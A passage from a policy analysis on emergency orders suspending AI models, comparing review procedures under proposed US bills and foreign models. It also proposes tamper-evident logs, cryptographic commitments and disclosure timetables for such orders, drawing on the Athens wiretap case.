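The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives has a much fuller procedure. A developer that receives a provisional order has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Commerce Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the application. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supports it. The developer can separately apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Congressional committees receive a copy of the order within three days.

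Delay by the Secretary works against the government. A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and if the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the case. A Secretary who missed the deadline would lose the order and could not simply issue another on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs new findings to renew it.

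The weakness is that courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, which might be on day 45, or never if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse. A hearing officer may conduct the earlier hearing, but the Secretary chooses that officer. Once there is a final order, the federal district court in Washington must set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit, and may overturn the order if it is unlawful or unreasonable.

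The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. Anthropic succeeded against the Pentagon with a different claim, that officials had used their powers to punish it for speaking. A court might read the exception broadly enough to hear such a claim, but Congress should say explicitly that a developer can bring it on the first day.

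Neither bill gives users a right of appeal. A hospital that lost access to a model would have to persuade the developer to challenge the order, or try an ordinary lawsuit as Legion did. If major users could submit written evidence at the first hearing, the decision-maker would learn about harm that neither side has much reason to investigate, and the process would take little extra time.

### An eighteen-day suspension under each model

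Suppose an order began on June 12, as Lutnick's did, and Anthropic objected the next day. The table shows the date by which each procedure would have produced its first ruling. The last column shows how many of the eighteen days a ruling against the order could have saved.

| Procedure | Who decides | First ruling due | Days saved at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export law, at the California court's speed | A judge | June 30, with no guarantee | 0 |
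| British notice | A minister and a judge | Before the order starts | 18 |
| British urgent warrant | A judge | June 17 | 13 |
| US foreign-intelligence directive | A judge | July 14 | 0 |
| US food recall | The agency | Hearing by June 14 | 16, if it decides the same day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The same Secretary | June 18 | 12 |
| FRONTIER Act, request to lift the order | The same Secretary | June 27 | 3 |
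| FRONTIER Act, hearing | The same Secretary | July 13 | 0 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the first answer would have come one day after Lutnick sent a letter letting some organisations use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Bargaining would thus have been faster than the bill's formal procedure, and officials would have kept the leverage that delay gives them.

The comparison depends on the reviewer's willingness to recognise a mistake as well as on speed, and an official seldom admits a mistake within a week of making it. Suppose, for illustration, that the order was wrong, and that a judge would recognise this 40% of the time and the Secretary 5% of the time. The British urgent procedure would then save 5.2 days on average (40% of 13), and the Kill Switch Act's petition 0.6 days (5% of 12). Even if the judge recognised the mistake only 5% of the time, the judge would be the better choice, because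 the ruling comes a day earlier and binds the minister.

If the order was right, the notice rule leaves a dangerous model online while a judge reads the papers. Under the urgent-warrant rule, the model goes offline at once, and officials risk losing the order only if they cannot justify it within three working days.

### Whether judges can decide that quickly

The strongest reason to keep judges out of the first few days is that they may lack the evidence or not understand it. The officials who know most about the danger may be unable to explain it in open court, and a judge who wrongly restores a model could contribute to a disaster. Judges have shared these doubts. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it was reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict (quoted in MeriTalk).

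A judge can find many of the worst faults in an order without technical knowledge. It takes an afternoon to check whether the order cites a law that covers it, gives facts, has an end date and explains why something narrower would not work. Lutnick's letter would have failed on most of these points. In the Pentagon case, Lin needed no technical knowledge to find that the department had written its justification after two of the three actions it was meant to support.

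Technical disputes are harder, but judges can get expert help. The US surveillance court can call on outside experts with security clearances, and British ministers must consult a technical board when a company asks them to review a notice. In a case like Fable 5, the court's expert could have the government and the developer run the same prompts on several models and report the results the next day. This would stop the two sides from arguing about what the model can do, although they could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

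The greater danger is probably that a hurried judge approves every order. Officials describe a catastrophe, the developer has had two days to prepare, and no judge wants to be blamed for restoring a model that goes on to cause harm. The court's approval would then make a bad order harder to challenge later.

The law can reduce this risk by requiring more evidence as time passes. At the first review, within three working days, the government would need to show only a lawful basis and specific facts that would justify the order if true. Approval at this stage would last a week. To keep the model offline longer, officials would have to prove those facts at a hearing where the developer can respond, and explain why a filter or a list of approved users would not be enough. A judge who is still unsure after the first review can leave the order in place for that week without approving a suspension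 of several months.

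## Recording and disclosing orders

A judge who reviews an order within three working days can question the officials who gave it, but a congressional committee that asks months later depends on what those officials and the developer wrote down at the time. When the four House members wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), they had to rely on "publicly available accounts and discussions with relevant experts" even for the order's legal form. They had to ask him which laws he had used, and when and through what channel officials had first raised their concern, all of which a good record would include.

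### What each side should write down

The authority and the developer should each keep a record, because each knows things the other doesn't.

| Item | The authority records | The developer records |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The order as sent, with annexes and its hash | The order as received, with its hash |
| Issuer | Who signed it, their post and the legal power | Who delivered it, and by what channel |
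| Approvals | Whom the issuer consulted, and who agreed or refused | Which officer authorised the shutdown |
| Times | When the issuer signed and sent it | When it arrived and when each measure took effect |
| Checks | Who confirmed it when the developer called | The number called, who answered and the result of any signature check |
| Scope | Whom and what the order was meant to block | What staff blocked, by product, seller and country, and what they could not do |
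| Lifting | The findings and conditions behind it | When access returned, and for whom |

People should make these entries as events happen, just as phone companies are already expected to do under wiretap rules. If the issuer skipped interagency review, the record should include that fact so that Congress doesn't have to wait for a hearing to find out, as it did after the June order.

Each amendment to an order needs its own entry, which should not overwrite earlier ones. Lutnick, for example, could change his list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 at any time. If he had removed a company on June 28 and put it back the next day, the original letter would show neither change.

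Both sides should keep these records for at least six years, the general time limit for civil suits against the US government. They can delete users' personal data much sooner.

### Comparing the two records

If every order has a serial number, the authority and the developer can exchange lists of numbers and hashes. They should do so the same day for a suspension and perhaps monthly for data demands, and they should explain any difference between the lists.

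| What the comparison finds | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Only the developer has the order | A forgery, or an official acting outside the procedure |
| Only the authority has the order | A lost or blocked message, the wrong recipient, or an order written afterwards to justify something already done |
| The numbers match but the hashes differ | Someone altered the text, or filed an amendment under the old number |
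| The text matches but the scope differs | The developer blocked too much, or missed a seller |
| Access returned before the authority lifted the order | A forged or misread message lifting it |

Comparing totals is a poor substitute for matching individual orders. In its annual *Wiretap Reports*, the Administrative Office of the US Courts tells Congress how many wiretaps federal and state officials have reported. The figure for 2014 was 3,554, but the four largest mobile carriers reported carrying out 10,712 that year. Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up* lists some innocent explanations that people had suggested. For instance, the courts might count taps that ended during the year while carriers counted those that began, or several carriers might each count the same order.

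These explanations are plausible, but *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up* (Gidari, 2016) found that none of them accounted for the difference, which grew in 2015. Outsiders could not settle the question because they could not match a carrier's tap to a court's order from the totals. If carriers and courts had recorded the same serial number for each order, a clerk could have listed the unmatched taps.

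### The Athens wiretaps

When intruders tapped phones on Vodafone Greece's network in 2004 and 2005, the company could not make such a comparison because it had only half of the system. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

Ericsson, which made the network's switches, sold a management program in which the phone company's staff entered each court-approved tap. Separate software in the switch carried out the taps and listed the active ones. An audit could find active taps with no matching request, which were probably illegal. In early 2003 a routine upgrade gave Vodafone the software that carried out taps, but the company had not bought the management program. Its network could therefore tap phones, but Vodafone had no list of approved taps to compare with the active ones.

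Buying the program might not have been enough, because an auditor who compared the two official lists could still have found nothing wrong. The intruders controlled what appeared on one of them. They altered 29 blocks of the switch's code so that they could start taps directly, and they stored the tapped numbers in a hidden area of memory, outside the official registry. They could also turn off the transaction log, and the alarm that should have warned staff that it was off, by adding six spaces to an ordinary command.

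The intruders gave themselves away by accident on January 24, 2005, when they updated their software and stopped some text messages from being delivered, which triggered fault reports. The switch regularly saved copies of its memory, mostly for repairs. Ericsson's investigators found the tapped numbers in these copies, and older copies helped them work out how long the tapping had lasted.

Other evidence was lost. The switch kept its transaction logs for only five days because billing data used the same storage. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchanges' management system. The upgrade erased the servers' access logs, and nobody had kept backups. The company also destroyed visitors' sign-in books when their six-month retention period ended. Investigators never identified the intruders. Greece's communications privacy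 authority fined Vodafone €76 million.

An AI developer should therefore keep its log of orders on a separate computer, where the engineers who control access to the models cannot edit it. At the first sign of a false or unexplained order, it should suspend every scheduled deletion that could destroy evidence. It can also check the log against records that people keep for other reasons. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest that call records could have exposed the taps, because calls to the tapped phones would have coincided with calls to the intruders' own handsets. A cloud company's billing data could show that a customer lost access to a model on a day for which the log contains no order.

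### Making later changes visible

Keeping the log on a separate computer does not stop the person in charge of that computer from rewriting it. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Staff compute the hash of the first entry, join it to the text of the second entry and hash the two together. They join that result to the third entry, and so on. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording the actions of AI agents, uses this method. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, *H* the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", the *n*th hash is

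*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ).

If someone later changes the time of receipt in entry 3 from 1:00 p.m. to 5:21 p.m., the hash of entry 3 changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who has kept a later hash can see that the log has changed.

But *AuditWeave* (2026), a paper on a similar log, points out that whoever controls the storage could change an entry and then recalculate the whole chain. The authority and the developer should therefore send each other the latest hash every day and lodge a copy with a court, so that a forger would have to change those copies too.

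To check a chain, an auditor has to read every entry, which is a problem if some of the orders are secret. A tree of hashes avoids this. If there are eight orders, the authority hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash is left, called the root, which it publishes. To prove that order 3 is in the log, it reveals order 3 and three hashes: that of order 4, the combined hash of orders 1 and 2, and the combined hash of orders 5 to 8. An outsider who combines these with the hash of order 3 should get the published root, without seeing the other seven orders.

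Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,024 (2^10) orders needs a proof of 10 hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. OpenAI would fill such a log in just under eight months at the rate it received requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

Much larger logs are also practical. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which proofs for a log of 80 million events were about 3 kilobytes each. A prototype in *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) took about 80 milliseconds to prove that a database of 15 million records had only ever been added to.

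The log's operator can still cheat by showing different roots to different people. This is a known risk in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) proves that an outsider cannot count on finding an accepted certificate in the log if the operator is dishonest. Even if the operator is honest, the outsider can count on finding it only after the time allowed for adding new entries has passed.

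An operator can sign each root, which makes it hard to deny having published it. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) distinguishes proving that a record belongs to one version of a log from proving that the next version continues it. Independent witnesses should check that each new version continues the last and compare the roots they have received. For AI orders, the witnesses could be a court, the developers and a university.

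### Committing to a secret order

An authority can prove later that a secret order existed, and what its text was, without revealing the text now. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for sealed surveillance orders in American courts. It relies on commitments, which *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares to locked boxes: nobody can read or change the message inside, but the keyholder can open the box in front of others. The simplest way to make a commitment is with a hash:

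1. The authority generates a random value of 32 bytes and joins it to the text of the order.
2. It hashes the two together and posts the hash in a public log, with the date on which secrecy ends.
3. It sends the text and the random value privately to the developer, which computes the hash and confirms that it is in the log before acting.
4. When secrecy ends, either side publishes the text and the random value, and anyone can recompute the hash.

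Without the random value, an outsider could hash a few thousand likely orders, such as "suspend Fable 5 from 8 p.m.", and look for a match. A standard form would make the guessing easier. Step 3 also helps against fraud, because a forger would have to break into the log as well as an official's email. A court should also keep a copy of the random value, because if only the authority holds it and an official loses it, nobody will be able to open the commitment.

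In a design by Frankle and colleagues, police also publish a mathematical proof that their request to a company matches a judge's order, without revealing either document. They mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, the prosecutor would have needed a commitment from a judge in the public log. Courts could also calculate national totals without revealing any one judge's figures, which took less than 20 seconds in a simulation with 1,000 judges.

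A government that suspends one AI model every few years needs only the hash and the random value. The fuller system could be worth building for data demands, which are frequent and usually secret. The authority should commit to each part of a demand separately, much as *Mandato* does with sensitive details, so that it can reveal the legal basis and the reasons without publishing the user's name.

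Even an unopened commitment can reveal information through who posts it and when. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a judge in a quiet district, whose new entry might warn a criminal gang. They suggest that a higher court could post the entry instead, or the judge could sign it anonymously as one of a group. An AI log would have few entries, so a new one posted the week after a major release would be easy to interpret. To hide the timing of orders, the authority could post once a day at a fixed time, adding a dummy entry on days without an order.

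### Orders that never reach the log

All these methods protect only what people enter in the log. If an official telephones a developer, who then removes a model, and neither records it, every hash will still be correct. An official can also enter a false reason, which the log will preserve unchanged.

Frankle and colleagues accept that technology cannot force people to record what they do, so they rely partly on the police and the company being able to check each other. If the police log one request and send a different one, the company can tell the judge, and the police can report a company that logs its answer wrongly. This fails if both sides want to hide the request. The last safeguard is at trial, where a judge can check that the police logged their request for data before they use that data as evidence. A suspension order rarely produces evidence for a trial, so AI orders need a different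 safeguard.

The law could bar anyone from punishing a developer for ignoring a demand that the authority has not logged. It could also require the developer to log, within an hour, any call in which an official asks it to restrict a model, and to send the official a copy of the entry. On June 12 that would have produced a dated account of the 1 p.m. call, which the official could have disputed that afternoon. A company that hopes to please the government may still leave the call out of the log. Informal requests to restrict outputs are the easiest to hide, because reporters will ask why a popular model disappeared without a log entry but are much less likely to notice a new filter.

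### The case for secrecy, and its costs

Commerce keeps its "is informed" letters private by choice. The regulation Lutnick cited, as reproduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets officials either notify a company individually or publish a notice in the Federal Register. It does not require them to publish the letters or keep any particular record of them. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the public learned the contents of Lutnick's letter from a Bloomberg report four days later.

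Officials can have good reasons for secrecy. If they publish a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, more people will use it, and the same prompts may work on other companies' models. A suspect who learns of a data demand can destroy evidence or flee. The facts behind an order may also expose an informant or an intercepted message. These reasons usually justify withholding particular details rather than the whole order. Keeping the prompts secret in June protected people, but officials could have named the legal basis without helping any attacker.

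Frankle and colleagues draw on the work of Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who handled surveillance requests, to describe the harms of sealing orders. Courts forget about sealed orders, so seals that were meant to be temporary become permanent. People who don't know about an order cannot appeal it. Companies usually find it cheaper to cooperate, and police avoid appeals that might set an unwelcome precedent. As a result, judges have "literally no appellate guidance".

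If orders to AI developers were secret, other companies could not tell which AI abilities alarm the government, and a court that examined one order could not compare it with earlier ones. Orders would also be easier to forge, because few people would know what a genuine one looks like.

Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order that would list the kind of data, the suspected crime, how long the seal lasts and why. For an order to an AI developer, the sheet could list the kind of measure, the legal basis, the reason for secrecy and the date it ends.

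A non-disclosure order, or gag order, forbids the recipient of an emergency order to reveal it. It should specify what the developer may not reveal, and until when. It should never stop the developer from calling the authority to verify the emergency order, consulting a lawyer, going to court or instructing the cloud companies that have to help. Nor should it require the developer to give its users a false explanation.

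The AI Kill Switch Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires more disclosure. Where practicable, the developer must tell users about an order and how it may affect them. It must also preserve the model's weights and operating data, and the Homeland Security Secretary must verify by audit or inspection that it has complied. The audit or inspection would provide a second account to compare with the developer's. However, freedom-of-information laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit, so the public might learn that an order existed but not whether the developer had blocked more than the order required.

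### What regular reports can add

Companies' transparency reports give outsiders some idea of how many secret demands there are. *Cloud Digital Forensic Readiness* (2025) found that cloud companies typically report how many requests they receive, how many accounts these affect, what legal documents support them and whether the requests are emergencies. But only Microsoft and Yahoo seemed to use a similar format, which makes it hard to compare companies.

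*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), which examines a European bill from 2017, recommends requiring communications companies to publish the number of requests they receive each year and the legal basis for them. It argues that publishing totals does not interfere with particular investigations, though some member states banned such reports at the time. This is convincing for a company that receives hundreds of requests. If a developer has received only one secret order, even the number can reveal something, so the developer could report a range or wait until the secrecy ends.

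AI developers should report in a common format and include informal requests to suspend or restrict a model, as well as any forged orders they have caught. The authority should publish its own count for each developer so that readers can compare it with the developer's. A legislature needs more than totals, so a committee with cleared staff should receive each order in full, including its secret annexes, within the three days that the FRONTIER Act allows.

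### How long secrecy should last

No study shows the best length for these periods. The defaults below are judgements about how quickly each reason for secrecy fades.

| Information | Default date of publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to any order, and the date its secrecy ends | The same day | It fixes the text and reveals very little |
| That a suspension order exists, with its issuer, legal basis and scope | Within 24 hours | Users can already see that the model is gone, and the authority can disown a forgery |
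| The text and reasons for a suspension, without the technical annex | After 7 days | Officials have time to remove sensitive details, while users can still challenge the order |
| An output restriction | After 30 days, or when the filter works if that is sooner | An earlier notice could direct people to the weakness |
| Prompts or other methods of attack | 90 days after the repair, or later if other models are still exposed | Other developers need time to test their own filters |
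| Notice to a user whose data police obtained | After 90 days | Investigators have time to secure evidence |
| Totals of orders and requests | Every six months | Readers can follow trends without identifying a case |

Secrecy should end automatically on these dates unless a judge extends it for a fixed period, based on new reasons. The developer should then be free to publish without asking permission, so that a temporary gag does not become permanent because a court or ministry forgot to lift it. The user whose data police obtained should receive the demand privately, and the user's name should never be made public.

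On this timetable, the Commerce Department would have confirmed the June order and its legal basis by June 13 and published the text and reasons on June 19, while both models were still offline. Amazon's prompts would have stayed secret until late September, 90 days after Fable 5 returned with its new filter.
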